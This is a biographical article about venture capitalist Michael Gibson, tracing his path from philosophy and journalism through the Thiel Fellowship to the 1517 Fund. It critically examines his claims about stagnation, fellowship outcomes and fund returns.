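# Michael Gibson: from the Thiel Fellowship to the 1517 Fund

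## Philosophy, writing and the move to Peter Thiel's office, to 2010

Michael Gibson is an American venture capitalist and writer who argues that universities hold back talented young people. From 2010 to 2015 he worked for the investor Peter Thiel and helped run the Thiel Fellowship, which paid young people to work on projects outside college. In 2015 he and Danielle Strachman, a former charter school principal, founded the 1517 Fund, a venture capital firm that mainly backs founders without degrees. Much of what follows about his earlier life comes from his interviews and his memoir, *Paper Belt on Fire* (2022).

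### Education and journalism

Gibson expected to become a philosophy professor. In a 2023 podcast interview, *Thiel Fellowship & Startup Investing*, he told Robert Leonard that the idea came from the author notes in books he read at eighteen. T. S. Eliot and Tom Wolfe had both done doctoral work, and he thought graduate school would give him time to read. He came to love philosophy for its own sake, though he says he always wanted to be a writer.

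Accounts of Gibson's degrees differ. The source closest to him is *Authors*, the contributors' page of Let Thousand Nations Bloom, a blog he helped start. It lists a bachelor's degree from New York University, a master's from the University of Chicago, and a spell at Oxford studying moral and political philosophy, from which he "stopped out". The host of OSV's podcast *The 1517 Rebellion* introduced him as having been at both Chicago and New York University "for undergrad". Johnathan Bi's *Rebel Oxford Philosopher Declares War on Universities* says he studied philosophy at all three universities but names no degrees. *Michael Patrick Gibson*, an entry in the business directory Zonebourse, also lists the New York bachelor's degree, and says he took his graduate degree at Chicago's centre in Paris in 2003. The blog's version is the most likely, since the directory supports it and the podcast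 host was making a quick introduction. The subject of the master's degree and the dates at Oxford remain unclear, and Gibson told Leonard that he had lost track of how many years he spent in graduate school.

Gibson left without his doctorate because, he says, academic philosophy had stagnated and philosophers were only making small refinements to existing views. In the basement of a bookshop he found *The New Journalism*, Tom Wolfe's anthology of reporting that used the techniques of novels and short stories, and it prompted him to drop out and write. In a conversation with Anderson (2022), the editor of *City Journal*, Gibson singled out the introduction, in which Wolfe describes reading Gay Talese's profile of the boxer Joe Louis and seeing that Talese had built it like a short story. *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, hired Gibson in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an editorial assistant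 who could also write stories, and he covered subjects from quantum computing to an ultrasound technique for brewing better beer.

In the autumn of 2007 the CIA telephoned Gibson, who had applied to be a political analyst, and asked whether he might prefer the clandestine service, which recruits and runs spies. Gibson writes that he applied because his father had died in 1978, three days after telling Gibson's mother that he was a spy, and Gibson hoped a security clearance would let him find out whether it was true. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog review of the memoir, the CIA tested his intelligence and personality, had him write essays and set out his values, and then turned him down. Gibson told Anderson that he "almost became a case officer", but it is hard to judge how close he came.

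According to the same review, Gibson joined the magazine only after the CIA rejected him. Gibson writes that he was already working there when the agency called, and the date of an interview he remembers conducting for the magazine supports his account. The interview, *Please Don't Give Me a Break!*, was with Max Levchin and appeared in MIT Technology Review on 15 August 2007. Levchin had co-founded the payments company PayPal, which he and his partners sold to eBay for more than $1.5 billion. Asked what he would tell his younger self, Levchin said he should not have taken a year off after the sale, because it was probably the most miserable year of his life.

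Gibson recalls Levchin adding that all his friends were starting companies. In the printed interview, Levchin says he prefers production to consumption but doesn't mention his friends. Gibson wondered who they were and discovered the "PayPal Mafia", the company's early staff, who had gone on to start or build several other firms. They included Elon Musk and Thiel. Gibson remembers Thiel as a libertarian hedge fund manager and something of a public intellectual. He wrote to Thiel's fund about a job and got no answer.

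### Seasteading and competitive government

His second approach to Thiel, about eighteen months later, came through seasteading, the project of building floating settlements that govern themselves. Patri Friedman left a software job at Google in 2008 to found the Seasteading Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, and Thiel gave it money. Gibson volunteered for it. In an April 2009 comment on the economics site Econlib (2009), he announced that he had started a blog with Friedman and Jonathan Wilde, called *Let a Thousand Nations Bloom*, to develop the idea of "competitive government".

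The reasoning behind that phrase is based on the economics of monopoly. Moving to another country is hard and founding a new one is close to impossible, so existing governments face little pressure to serve people well. If both became easy, governments would have to compete for residents as firms compete for customers. The most detailed plan on the blog came from a guest, the education entrepreneur Michael Strong, in *Ten Practical Steps Towards Creating a Nozickian Utopia of Utopias* (2009). His first step was for a private developer to build a city in a poor country, run it under a legal system as good as Singapore's or Hong Kong's, and share the profits with the host country's government and citizens.

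In the weeks before Strong's post, the blog had described government as an industry and governance as the service it supplies. It had also cited medieval Bergen, a cramped wooden town where the danger of fire drove people to share a single kitchen and ban lamps from dark corridors. The blogger concluded that a system that lets rules change to suit local needs matters more than any particular set of rules. Another post used Herbert Simon's fable of two watchmakers to argue that a modular government recovers faster from a catastrophe. In the fable, one watchmaker builds his watches in small modules and loses little when the telephone interrupts him, while the other has to start again from the first gear. Earlier that summer, Let a Thousand Nations Bloom (2009) had run a "Secession Week", which praised secession as the peaceful alternative to revolution.

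A group produced the blog, so not every line can be attributed to Gibson, but he certainly commissioned some of it. In February 2010 he asked for a discussion of what the right of exit might contribute to arguments between libertarians and communitarians, who give more weight to the claims of community. The subject mattered to the blog because competitive government only works if people can leave. The resulting essay, *Community, Exit, and Liberty* (2010), published in Studies in Emergent Order, challenged both camps. It argued that democracies are spontaneous orders, patterns that arise without anyone directing them, and therefore differ from states. Gibson's entry on the blog also lists work for the *Atlantic Monthly* and pieces in *Forbes* and *Fast Company*, but it gives no dates for them, and he or a colleague wrote it after he had joined Thiel.

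Gibson's link with seasteading lasted well beyond the blog. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Seasteading Institute* list him as an unpaid board member for every fiscal year from 2014 to 2021. His name is missing for 2013 and from 2022 onwards, so Zonebourse, which still shows him on the board, is out of date. ProPublica's summaries for 2010 to 2012 name no board members, so he may have served then, though there is no sign that he did. The institute was small, taking in $64,155 and spending $239,485 in 2016.

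### The job with Thiel

Gibson was freelancing in Los Angeles when a job opened in Thiel's office. He told Leonard that he heard about it at Ephemerisle, a festival on the water in the Sacramento River Delta that grew out of the seasteading movement. Some of Thiel's employees there mentioned that Thiel needed a researcher and writer. According to Astral Codex Ten, however, Gibson's blog posts caught Thiel's attention. Both could be true, because the two circles overlapped and people in Thiel's office read blogs of this kind. The magazine Reason reported that Thiel and Friedman first met at a dinner arranged by employees of Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund, who were fans of Friedman's blog.

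Thiel had also left a conventional career. According to Stanford Law School's *On Innovation, Entrepreneurialism, and Law*, he studied philosophy and then law at Stanford, left a New York law firm within a year, traded derivatives at Credit Suisse and returned to California in 1996 to start an investment fund. He co-founded PayPal in 1998 and later started Clarium and Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. An early investment in Facebook helped make him a billionaire before he was forty.

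Gibson says that when the two men met, they talked about philosophy and René Girard, the French theorist of crowds and scapegoats whom Thiel admired, and not about finance. Thiel then asked him to help teach a class at Stanford Law School that winter and to work as an analyst at the hedge fund in the meantime. Gibson thought he might stay a year and then go back to writing and being poor. He started on 27 September 2010, the day Thiel announced the fellowship.

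The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the memoir for Econlib, writes that Thiel's firm hired Gibson primarily for the teaching. A profile of Gibson on the podcast Going Deep with Aaron also mentions research for Thiel's "global macro" fund, a hedge fund that bets on large economic movements, such as changes in currencies or interest rates.

The course, "Sovereignty, Globalization, and Technological Change", ran in the winter quarter. That must mean early 2011, because Thiel mentions in an interview published by Stanford Law School that the computer Watson had won at *Jeopardy!* the week before. In one class, he asked a packed room whether starting a company is in some way like starting a country. Gibson had founded his blog on more or less the same question, which partly explains why Thiel wanted a former philosopher from the seasteading world to help him teach. In the interview, Thiel also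 distinguished globalization, which he defined as copying and spreading things that already work, from technology, which he defined as making things qualitatively better.

Over the next five years, Gibson held titles at two of Thiel's organisations. He was a principal at Thiel Capital, an investment firm, and vice president for grants at the Thiel Foundation, the charity that ran the fellowship. The filings in ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* are those of a private foundation, with Thiel as chairman of the board. Zonebourse dates Gibson's post at Thiel Capital from 2010 and his post at the foundation from 2011. But it also says Thiel founded Thiel Capital in 2011, which contradicts the first date. Gibson describes his first desk as being on the hedge fund's trading floor, so he may have worked for the fund first and taken the Thiel Capital title later.

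### Stagnation and the Paper Belt

Gibson and Thiel also both held the stagnation thesis, the view that technological progress outside computing and communications has slowed since the early 1970s. In a passage on LessWrong, the writer Jason Crawford names the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon as its other main proponents. Gibson writes in his memoir that progress has been flat since about 1971, but Thiel dated the slowdown later, telling his Stanford interviewer in 2011 that there had been less progress over the previous 20 to 25 years.

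Gibson gave Anderson his own evidence in November 2022. He began with a woman in his family who was born in the 1890s, before radio and aeroplanes, and died in 1980, having seen a man on the moon. He said life expectancy at birth rose from about 45 years in 1900 to 73 in 1980, but has gained only three or four years since the early seventies. He granted that fracking was a major innovation in energy, but pointed to the lack of progress on nuclear fusion and geothermal energy. He added that people now travel more slowly than they once could, because the supersonic airliner Concorde went out of service in the early 2000s.

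Gibson's life expectancy figure is too low. Dan Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, a compilation of Thiel's own arguments, puts life expectancy for American men at 67.1 years in 1970 and 75.6 in 2010, a gain of eight and a half years and more than double what Gibson allowed. These numbers still show a slowdown, but a milder one. On Gibson's figures, Americans' life expectancy rose by about a third of a year annually up to 1980. On Wang's, men's rose by about a fifth of a year annually between 1970 and 2010.

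Even that milder slowdown may be weak evidence about invention. Life expectancy at birth is an average, and saving a baby raises it far more than saving a seventy-year-old. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics cut deaths among the young in the first part of the twentieth century, and a country can only make that gain once. The curve would have flattened even if medicine had kept improving at the same pace after 1970.

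A defender of the thesis can reply that this arithmetic has no bearing on energy or aircraft, and can cite Thiel's interview at Stanford for the further point that the slowdown was uneven. The lightly regulated internet advanced quickly while drugs and energy, both heavily regulated, lagged, and Thiel took this as a sign that rules were holding invention back. The reply is good for transport and energy but weaker for medicine, because the human body may be harder to improve than software regardless of regulation. Gibson conceded to Anderson that the rate of progress is tough to measure, and said the best way to get a sense of the argument was qualitative.

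According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the memoir, Gibson thinks invention survives only in the gaps between established institutions, which either stamp it out or live off it until it dies. On this view, the American frontier was once such a gap, and a floating city would be a new one.

Gibson calls these powers the "Paper Belt." The name plays on the Rust Belt, the Midwestern region of declining heavy industry, and covers the cities from Washington to Boston whose institutions work by issuing paper. As he explained it on *Going Deep with Aaron*, Washington prints money, visas and laws, companies incorporate on paper in Delaware, New York prints the media, and Harvard and MIT print diplomas. He also predicted that within ten years these industries would be as hollowed out as the Midwest's, and added, "I am dedicated to lighting the paper belt on fire."

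According to Astral Codex Ten, Gibson wanted to begin with charter cities, new towns where a government agrees to let different rules apply. He and Thiel decided it was too early for that, and Thiel asked him to work on the fellowship.

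## Running the Thiel Fellowship, 2010 to 2015

On Gibson's first morning in the job, a colleague told him they had to go to Thiel's house. On a flight from New York the night before, Thiel's team had come up with the idea of paying people to leave college. They called it the "anti-Rhodes scholarship", after the award that sends graduates to Oxford, and Thiel was going to announce it that day at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference. Gibson said on The Investor's Podcast that they were still discussing the details backstage. Thiel then went on stage and spoke as if applications were already open.

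Strachman arrived about two weeks later. In *A drop in the ocean*, an essay in 1517's newsletter, she recalls that she had no job when Lindy Fishburne, a director of the Thiel Foundation, called about a new programme and told her "they have no one running it."

Thiel and his colleagues had the idea for the fellowship before Gibson or Strachman was involved, so later profiles that call the two co-founders give them too much credit for it. Strachman says in Narratives' *Venture Capital and Education with Danielle Strachman* that she was on the "founding team". Gibson says he ended up "co-running" the programme with Thiel and others until 2015. Both descriptions seem fair. Martins (2026), in *Permission to Think For Yourself*, credits a former educator and school founder, who must be Strachman, with helping to design how the programme selected and supported fellows. By June 2015, Jack Abraham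 was the fellowship's executive director and Gibson was a senior advisor.

### The rules

Two days after the conference, the Thiel Foundation published the terms. It would give $100,000 each to 20 people under 20, along with two years of mentoring from Thiel's network. Teams of up to four could apply. A flier from the Thiel Foundation (2010) set a deadline of 31 December and required applicants to be under 20 on 15 December.

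Neither document made clear whether the $100,000 covered one year or two, which may be why Kling's review for Econlib gives the sum as $100,000 a year. The grant was $100,000 in total. The Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces Inaugural Class of 20 Under 20 Thiel Fellows* promised each fellow that amount "during their two-year tenure". One of those fellows, John Marbach, left halfway through. According to Henson's *Why I Came Back* (2015), he returned to Wake Forest University in January 2013 and gave up the remaining $50,000. Much later, the foundation doubled the grant to $200,000 (Thiel Foundation, 2025) and then raised it to $250,000 (Thiel Foundation, 2026), still spread over two years.

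Gibson told Anderson that the fellowship had two conditions: applicants had to be 19 or younger, and they had to be out of school when they received the money. The Thiel Foundation (2015) raised the age limit to 22 because hundreds of 21- and 22-year-olds had asked to apply anyway. It gave the old limit as 20, so either it had already relaxed the rule by a year or someone had misread the programme's original name, "20 Under 20". Five of the 20 fellows in the 2015 class were 21 or 22.

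In Gibson's time, fellows couldn't be enrolled in a degree, but they could sometimes already have one. Andrew Hsu, in the first class, had honours degrees in three sciences and left a doctorate at Stanford to join. Gibson told Locke (2015), in *Raise a Glass*, that "the bar is especially high" for graduates, which implies they could still get in. But Xconomy's *Thiel Foundation Names New Class of College Dropout-Entrepreneurs* (2015) reported that fellows had to stop before earning a degree, and the Thiel Fellowship's *FAQ* now excludes graduates.

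### The case for leaving college

The fellowship's age limit was meant to reach people at 19, before they owed too much for tuition. Gibson told Anderson that someone who has spent $100,000 to $200,000 on tuition has to pay it off, and that the obvious way is to become a management consultant or an investment banker, because starting a company or writing a novel looks too risky.

Gibson admitted that debt mattered less than he had expected. Many people who came through the programme didn't have much of a debt problem, and he gave that as the reason the age range changed. He began to suspect that the exciting jobs didn't exist. Until recently, he said, a nuclear engineering graduate would have been foolish to expect work in the field. This applies the stagnation thesis to careers, and it suggests that getting students out of college early would not be enough.

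Gibson also thought universities were too slow. Students spend years mastering what others already know before anyone trusts them to add to it, and he believed that a few teenagers had already reached the frontier of their subject. He told Leonard that one young man at MIT could have tested out of the lower-level computer science courses but had to sit through them anyway.

The third argument came from Girard, who thought that people learn what to want by copying each other. Gibson told OSV that people become more alike when they compete for the same prize. In his account, American teenagers compete for a small number of places at famous colleges by trying to impress admissions committees, so they end up resembling one another. Gibson said Thiel added that people who are more alike have fewer new ideas.

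If this is right, the contest does its damage before students reach Harvard, and paying them to leave comes too late to prevent it. At least eight of the 24 fellows in the first class had already won that contest and studied at Harvard, Yale, MIT or Stanford.

The fellowship also became a prize in itself. In 2015 it accepted 20 people from 2,800 applications, less than 1 per cent, which made it much harder to get into than Harvard. Martins calls it "one of the most sought-after credentials in Silicon Valley". By Girard's reasoning, ambitious teenagers should now be growing more alike as they compete for it. When Jim O'Shaughnessy, OSV's host, put a version of this to the pair, Strachman said she used to remind fellows that what they were building was cool, but being a Thiel Fellow was not. Gibson said he didn't mind people seeking status if they did it by working on hard problems such as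 fusion. That would be a good outcome, but his point is separate from the claim that competition makes people less creative.

### Finding and judging applicants

The foundation offered to send speakers to schools and student groups, and Gibson visited many campuses. More than 400 people applied in the first round. In 2012 the team rented Mission High School in San Francisco for a conference to meet applicants beyond the finalists. The conference grew into a twice-yearly summit where young people could pitch for $1,000 grants.

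Gibson and Strachman interviewed candidates and discussed them with Thiel, who sometimes turned people down on instinct. Strachman told Narratives that they asked themselves whether they had more or less energy after talking to someone. They also looked for what they called "hyperfluency", the ability to discuss a subject in depth and still explain it to an outsider. When a candidate's ideas were too technical for them, they asked for help. Physicists, some of them from Stanford, interviewed Austin Russell, a teenager with ambitious plans for lasers, and reported that his work was wild but "not outside the bounds of sanity".

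Thiel had another test, also taken from Girard. In Girard's reading of myth, the scapegoat is usually both an insider and an outsider, as Oedipus was in Thebes. Thiel thought creative people tended to be both as well, and Gibson says he used the idea when deciding whom to hire or back. The idea is suggestive but loose, since almost anyone can be described as an outsider in some respect.

The foundation asked early applicants for their SAT scores, and when it announced the first class, it boasted that one fellow had 5,580 points across five tests. Dylan Field, who later co-founded the design software company Figma, refused to share his. Gibson told OSV that the scores "did not matter in the end" and did little to predict how people would fare. He likes to say that "courage is in shorter supply than genius." He also came to think that above some threshold creativity is separate from IQ, and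 that many people with high IQs are conformists who never invent anything.

These are his impressions from five years of interviews, and he gave no figures for them. The fellowship would also be a poor place to test his point about scores, because most of its applicants were very bright. When everyone in a group scores highly, the small differences between them won't predict much, even if scores matter a lot in the whole population. For the same reason, height is a weak guide to who will score the most points in professional basketball. Courage is even harder to measure, because people easily see it in hindsight in anyone who succeeded.

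### Grants to scientists

Strachman writes that, besides his work on the fellowship, Gibson headed the foundation's grants to "scientists working on the fringe", but it is not clear which grants he made. In its announcement of the first class, the foundation mentioned that Thiel funded the longevity research of Cynthia Kenyon and Aubrey de Grey, but it gave no amounts and did not connect Gibson with either of them. The foundation also ran Breakout Labs, a programme for science companies too young to interest ordinary investors. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *The Thiel Foundation*, Breakout Labs gave each company up to $350,000 and two years of mentoring. Gibson may have been involved in this too, though nothing connects him to a particular company.

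Gibson's views on science funding are better documented. In his memoir, as quoted by Kling, he writes that America's National Institutes of Health gives only 2 per cent of its money to scientists under 35. He thinks this is backwards if people do their most creative work in their twenties and thirties. Younger scientists are probably less neglected than the figure suggests, since many work on grants held by older lab heads.

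### Vitalik Buterin and Ethereum

Vitalik Buterin is probably the most famous fellow from Gibson's time. He created Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers) that can run programs as well as track payments. He had some contact with the fellowship in 2012. While checking dates for his memoir, Gibson discovered that the team had met Buterin for lunch in late 2013, five days after Buterin wrote the first draft of the white paper that set out Ethereum's design. Buterin received his fellowship a few months later.

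Gibson says "we helped launch Ethereum" and describes giving advice and holding regular meetings at a time when the people around Buterin had large egos and conflicting plans. He also promoted the first public sale of ether, Ethereum's currency. He wasn't sure whether the sale was in 2013 or 2014, but it must have been 2014, given the date of the white paper. He bought no ether himself, which he calls one of the worst financial decisions of his life.

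The support may well have mattered, since few people then cared about any blockchain except Bitcoin. But Buterin had written down his idea before the foundation gave him any money.

### Dylan Field and Figma

Field is a better example of what the grant could do. In 2012 he was a student at Brown University, and Gibson remembers Figma as "just two guys in a dorm room". Strachman says Field credits the fellowship with getting him to San Francisco and buying bunk beds for him and his co-founder, Evan Wallace. Fortune (2025) reports that Field's mother "wasn't thrilled" because she worried about his career without a degree. Field said he most valued the uninterrupted time to build his idea. Figma didn't release its software to the public until 2016, about two years after his grant would have run out.

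Gibson told Anderson in November 2022 that Adobe had "just acquired Figma for $20 billion", and he said much the same to Leonard the following year. Adobe had only agreed to buy Figma, and the two companies called off the deal in December 2023 after European and British regulators objected.

Figma went public in July 2025, and the next month Fortune estimated Field's wealth at about $5 billion. By June 2026 Forbes estimated it at $1.1 billion. Field owns about 9 per cent of Figma, so if most of his wealth is in its shares, the company was worth roughly $12 billion by then. That is well below Adobe's offer, but still a remarkable result for a company that began with a $100,000 grant.

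### Critics and results

Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary and Harvard president, said in 2013 that the fellowship was "the single most misdirected bit of philanthropy" of the decade, and accused Thiel of bribing people to drop out. Astral Codex Ten quotes an earlier attack by the journalist Jacob Weisberg, who predicted that fellows would "halt their intellectual development at the onset of adulthood" and concentrate on getting rich young instead of helping others or pursuing knowledge for its own sake.

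Weisberg was right about some of the fellows. The 2015 class included the founders of an apartment rental app, a marketplace for second-hand goods and a company that made animated GIFs. But he was wrong about others, such as Laura Deming, who had entered MIT at 14 and became a fellow at 17 to raise money for research on ageing, and Eden Full, who was installing cheap sun-tracking solar panels in two Kenyan villages.

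In reply, Gibson told Anderson that the programme set out to show that people don't need a credential to have a fulfilling career. He counts fellows who found jobs as well as those who founded large companies. He added that the idea no longer seems shocking, and he is right. EdSurge's *How a Billionaire’s Fellowship Spread Skepticism About College’s Value* (2023) reported that the share of young people who call a degree very important had fallen from 74 to 41 per cent in ten years. Opinion has moved in his direction, but that doesn't show that the people who changed their minds were right to.

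A harder objection is that people this able would have succeeded anyway. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Bill Gates, who would probably have built Microsoft even if he had stayed at Harvard for another two years. Palmer Luckey, an even closer case, missed the fellowship's application deadline and still founded the virtual reality company Oculus, although Thiel invested in it. Higher Ed Dive adds that fellows got money, industry connections and prestige, so we can learn little from them about ordinary dropouts.

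Gibson comes close to conceding this. He told Leonard that meeting Buterin was like meeting the basketball player LeBron James, who was so plainly different as a teenager that comparing him with other people's children made no sense. Gibson's defence would be that colleges hold such people back, and Field's experience gives this some support. A proper test would compare fellows with the finalists who narrowly missed out, but Gibson offers no such comparison. The objection is also awkward for Summers, because if the fellows would have thrived either way, leaving college can't have done them much harm.

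The figures for whole cohorts come mostly from the foundation. EdSurge (2015) reported in February 2015 that, by the foundation's count, 83 fellows had raised $72 million from investors, earned $29 million in revenue and sold two companies for a combined $17 million. Four months later the foundation put the money raised at more than $142 million and the revenue at $41 million, and said that fellows had created 375 jobs. It is odd that the money raised nearly doubled so quickly, but one or two large investments could explain it, or the February figures may have been out of date.

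A few companies probably account for most of these sums. Astral Codex Ten estimated that 200 to 250 people had been fellows over about 12 years, and that at least eight had founded companies worth more than $1 billion. Other companies did badly. Locke reported that Hsu's educational games company, Airy Labs, had made "big cuts". Max Chafkin, Thiel's biographer, describes the early programme as badly run, with favouritism, unqualified staff and no structure. He writes that many fellows felt like failures, and that mental health problems and drug abuse followed. "Unqualified" seems harsh on Strachman, who had founded a school, but neither she nor Gibson had run anything like the fellowship before.

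Gibson told Anderson that "a handful" of fellows went back to school. The foundation counted six in February 2015, and Locke put the number at ten that June. Many more have returned since. A news report reposted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Peter Thiel Paid 271 Students to Drop Out* found that about a quarter of all fellows went back and finished their degrees, which would be nearly 70 people. Thiel said they "got way more out of it by going back" after starting their businesses.

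## Founding and building the 1517 Fund, 2015 to 2026

While they ran the fellowship, Gibson and Strachman tried to introduce fellows to venture capitalists, with little success. Strachman recalls in 1517's newsletter that investors wouldn't take a meeting to comment on a fellow's pitch. Investors who liked a young person usually offered them a job at a company they had already backed. She and Gibson decided to become investors themselves.

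### Breakfast with Thiel

They pitched the idea to Thiel over breakfast in 2015, without telling him beforehand what they wanted to discuss. They brought a single page estimating what the fellowship's $100,000 grants would have earned as investments. Eight start-ups stood out, including Figma and the Indian hotel company OYO. The estimate made their record look better than it was, because the fellowship had received no shares for its grants and the gains existed only on paper.

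Thiel asked Gibson and Strachman how much they wanted to raise, and they said $10 million. After a long silence, he told them to raise $15 million and promised $4 million of it himself. Strachman had been terrified of asking her boss for his blessing to leave. After the front door closed behind them, she and Gibson high-fived.

To find the other $11 million, they wrote 300 individual emails with a homemade slide deck attached. They asked whether there was anyone they should talk to, but didn't ask for money. Friends steered them towards family offices, firms that manage a rich family's wealth. The father of one of Strachman's old boyfriends told her to double the minimum investment stated in the deck because people would bargain it down by half, which she says they did every time.

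One potential investor wanted to see them make two investments first. The fund didn't exist yet, so they used their savings, about $150,000 between them. One company failed, and the other, Fountain, grew into a large human resources platform. Eight months after the breakfast, they closed the first fund at $20 million with 30 limited partners, investors who don't manage the fund. Many were from abroad, and few were from the Bay Area.

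### The name and the business

The 1517 Fund is named after the year Martin Luther protested against the sale of indulgences, pieces of paper that the Catholic Church said would help people out of purgatory. In Something Ventured's *Transcript of 1517 Fund with Danielle Strachman and Michael Gibson*, a podcast interview from 2025, Gibson says he and Strachman see the college diploma as the modern indulgence. They also liked the number because people would ask about it if they saw it on a T-shirt.

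Apart from its theological references, the 1517 Fund is an ordinary venture capital firm. It buys small stakes in young companies and hopes to sell them years later, when a bigger company buys the start-up or its shares list on a stock exchange. Most start-ups fail, so a few huge gains have to cover all the losses, a pattern investors call the power law. A fund's managers, called general partners, typically charge about 2 per cent of the fund each year and keep a fifth of the profit. On a $20 million fund, that fee is about $400,000 a year, which has to cover salaries, travel and all other expenses. Strachman says the firm keeps salaries modest and spends money on staff and events instead. She scorns small funds whose partners pay themselves more than $350,000.

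Gibson is still one of the two general partners. He and Strachman assess founders together. He also helps raise money and writes for the firm's newsletter. On their business cards, her title is "professional fairy godmother" and his is "antithetical scholar". 1517 Fund's website lists two other investing partners, Zak Slayback and Nick Arnett. Arnett worked with Gibson and Strachman at the fellowship and has never been a university student.

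### Choosing founders

The firm likes to be the first investor in a company. Strachman says it invests $100,000 when a company has only an idea, or $500,000 to $1 million when it has some kind of prototype, and aims to own 7 to 10 per cent. A $500,000 investment for that stake values the company at roughly $5 million to $7 million. The cheques have grown; Gibson says they began at about $250,000. The firm also gives away more than 200 grants of $1,000 a year and runs a camp for about 30 teenagers. The campers asked such advanced questions on visits to portfolio companies that Strachman and Gibson began inviting some of them to calls where they vet possible investments.

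An 18-year-old with an idea has no sales figures to check, so much depends on character. Gibson told Jim O'Shaughnessy that he looks for curiosity combined with ambition, because people who teach themselves science can also teach themselves to manage. He worries about founders who blame the world for their troubles, for instance by complaining that a sillier company has raised more money. Strachman avoids the "ATM founder", who gets in touch only when he needs cash.

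Gibson admits that he and Strachman often misjudge founders. When one founder cried while pitching to them, Gibson thought he was being manipulative and Strachman thought he was sincere. The founder's company has since done extremely well. Gibson also compares some of his young founders to bad drivers in cars with five rocket engines, who hit every wall and still go further than anyone else. If he is right about them, strong technology can make up for weak character, and investors who screen for character will sometimes turn away the best investments.

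In 2018, with one cheque left to write from the first fund, the partners deliberately broke their own rule and began backing scientists. Researchers in rockets, fusion and quantum computing had been approaching them for some time, because Gibson had handled grants for unusual science at the Thiel Foundation. A later programme, described in 1517 Fund's *Flux Capacitor 2026*, invests $100,000 in each team of researchers who want to pause or leave academic careers. Gibson wrote the announcement for the 2025 round, according to 1517 Fund's newsletter.

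The 1517 Fund backs people with doctorates, which looks odd for a firm named after a protest against diplomas. O'Shaughnessy raised a related objection, that founders without degrees end up hiring PhDs when the work gets hard. Gibson replied that almost everyone who wants that level of knowledge has had to get it at a university, and predicted that AI tutors would change this. Strachman said only that people should choose the path that suits them, whether founding a company or doing a doctorate. Marathon Fusion, one of the firm's companies, expected to need PhDs but did well by hiring its interns, who were graduate students and therefore also university-trained.

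Most of the portfolio follows the original rule. When an investor in the second fund asked what share of founders had no degree, Strachman estimated 85 to 90 per cent, and the investor was surprised that 1517 was doing what it had said it would.

### Four funds

Strachman's account of the four funds, which she published in October 2025, gives these figures:

| Fund | Her date | Size | Time to raise |
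|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2015 | $20 million | 8 months |
| II | 2019 | $24 million | 2.5 years |
| III | Early 2022 | $80 million | 4 months |
| IV | Early 2025 | $100 million | Still raising in October 2025 |

Strachman concludes that fundraising is "99% market, 1% you". The second fund was the hardest to raise, and the firm closed it during the pandemic with little more than half of the $40 million it wanted. The firm raised the third a year after its first big success and just before technology shares fell, when investors replied to emails with offers of $5 million or $10 million. By the fourth, few start-ups had been going public, so limited partners had got little money back to reinvest.

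The $100 million looks like a target, because the fourth fund had reached only its first close when she gave the figure. After a first close, a fund can start investing while it goes on raising money. In an invitation to a "last close" call, 1517 Fund asked for all commitments by 12 May, which must mean May 2026, since the fund was still open in October 2025. F4's *1517 Fund Activity*, a page that collects news about the firm, had already listed the fund as closed in 2025, but that was probably the first close.

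The fourth fund's final size is uncertain. Strachman's four figures add up to $224 million, but the firm's website lists only "$175mm+" in committed capital. The first three funds account for $124 million of that, which would leave about $51 million for the fourth. The website may be out of date, or the fund may have raised well under $100 million. Private funds in the United States normally report to the Securities and Exchange Commission how much they have raised, so a filing could confirm the amount.

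### Luminar, Loom and Lambda

The first fund invested in 43 companies, and two of them produced nearly all the money it has returned. One was Luminar, which made lidar, a laser sensor that helps cars detect their surroundings. Its founder, Austin Russell, was the teenager whose laser plans the fellowship had asked physicists to check. In *Zero to $3.4 Billion* (2020), 1517 Fund recalls spotting him and his mother at a coffee shop at MIT while he was still deciding whether to go to university.

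Luminar went public in December 2020 by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that lists its shares and then looks for a private business to merge with. The deal valued Luminar at $3.4 billion. According to Strachman, Luminar returned four times the first fund's money to investors.

The second success was Loom, which makes a tool for recording video messages. It sold for just under $1 billion in 2023 and returned the fund's money once more. Loom's co-founder Joe Thomas says on the firm's website that Gibson and Strachman sent him money before the paperwork was done, because the company was 48 hours from running out of cash.

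An early investor's share of a company shrinks each time the company sells new shares to later investors. The fund's return from Loom was about $20 million, which equalled the size of the fund and was 2 per cent of the sale price. The firm now aims to own 7 to 10 per cent of a company when it first invests.

Investors measure these results by DPI (distributions to paid-in capital), the money a fund has returned to its investors divided by the money they put in. Strachman puts the first fund's DPI at 4.5. Four from Luminar and one from Loom make five, so she must have rounded up at least one of those figures. A DPI of 4.5 is still excellent, since most venture funds never return three times their investors' money. But without Luminar, the first fund would so far have returned at most what investors put in, and perhaps only half of it.

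Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025 and sold its semiconductor division for $110 million (F4). Limited partners who had cashed out early kept their gains, while anyone still holding the shares lost almost everything. In 2020, 1517 had presented Luminar as its answer to Summers, who had called the fellowship misdirected. The investment did make a profit, but Luminar is no longer a good example of a dropout building a lasting company.

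The first fund's next big return could come from Lambda, which started as a photo-sharing app and now rents out graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. F4 reports that Lambda raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $5.9 billion. That valuation is more than half of the "$10bn+" that 1517's website gives as the combined value of its portfolio companies, in which the firm owns only small stakes. In October 2025 Strachman wrote that buyers kept offering more for the fund's Lambda shares and that the partners were refusing to sell.

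She told Something Ventured that the first fund would eventually return more than ten times its investors' money. That would take at least another $110 million, most of it presumably from Lambda. She also expected "some big news" from the company in the first quarter of 2026. This sounds like a stock market listing, but it is unclear whether one followed. The partners can't wait indefinitely, because the fund was in its tenth year in 2025 and can extend its life only twice, by a year each time.

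### The $200 million claim

A DPI of 4.5 on a $20 million fund means about $90 million in distributions. But in November 2022 Gibson told Anderson that the firm had returned $200 million.

These figures understate the gap at the time, because Loom was not sold until a year later. Without that sale, the first fund had returned $70 million to $80 million. The second and third funds probably did not supply the rest, since Strachman wrote three years later that both needed more time. The general partners' share of the profit cannot explain the gap either. If investors received $80 million after the partners took the usual fifth of the gains, the fund's total proceeds were only $95 million.

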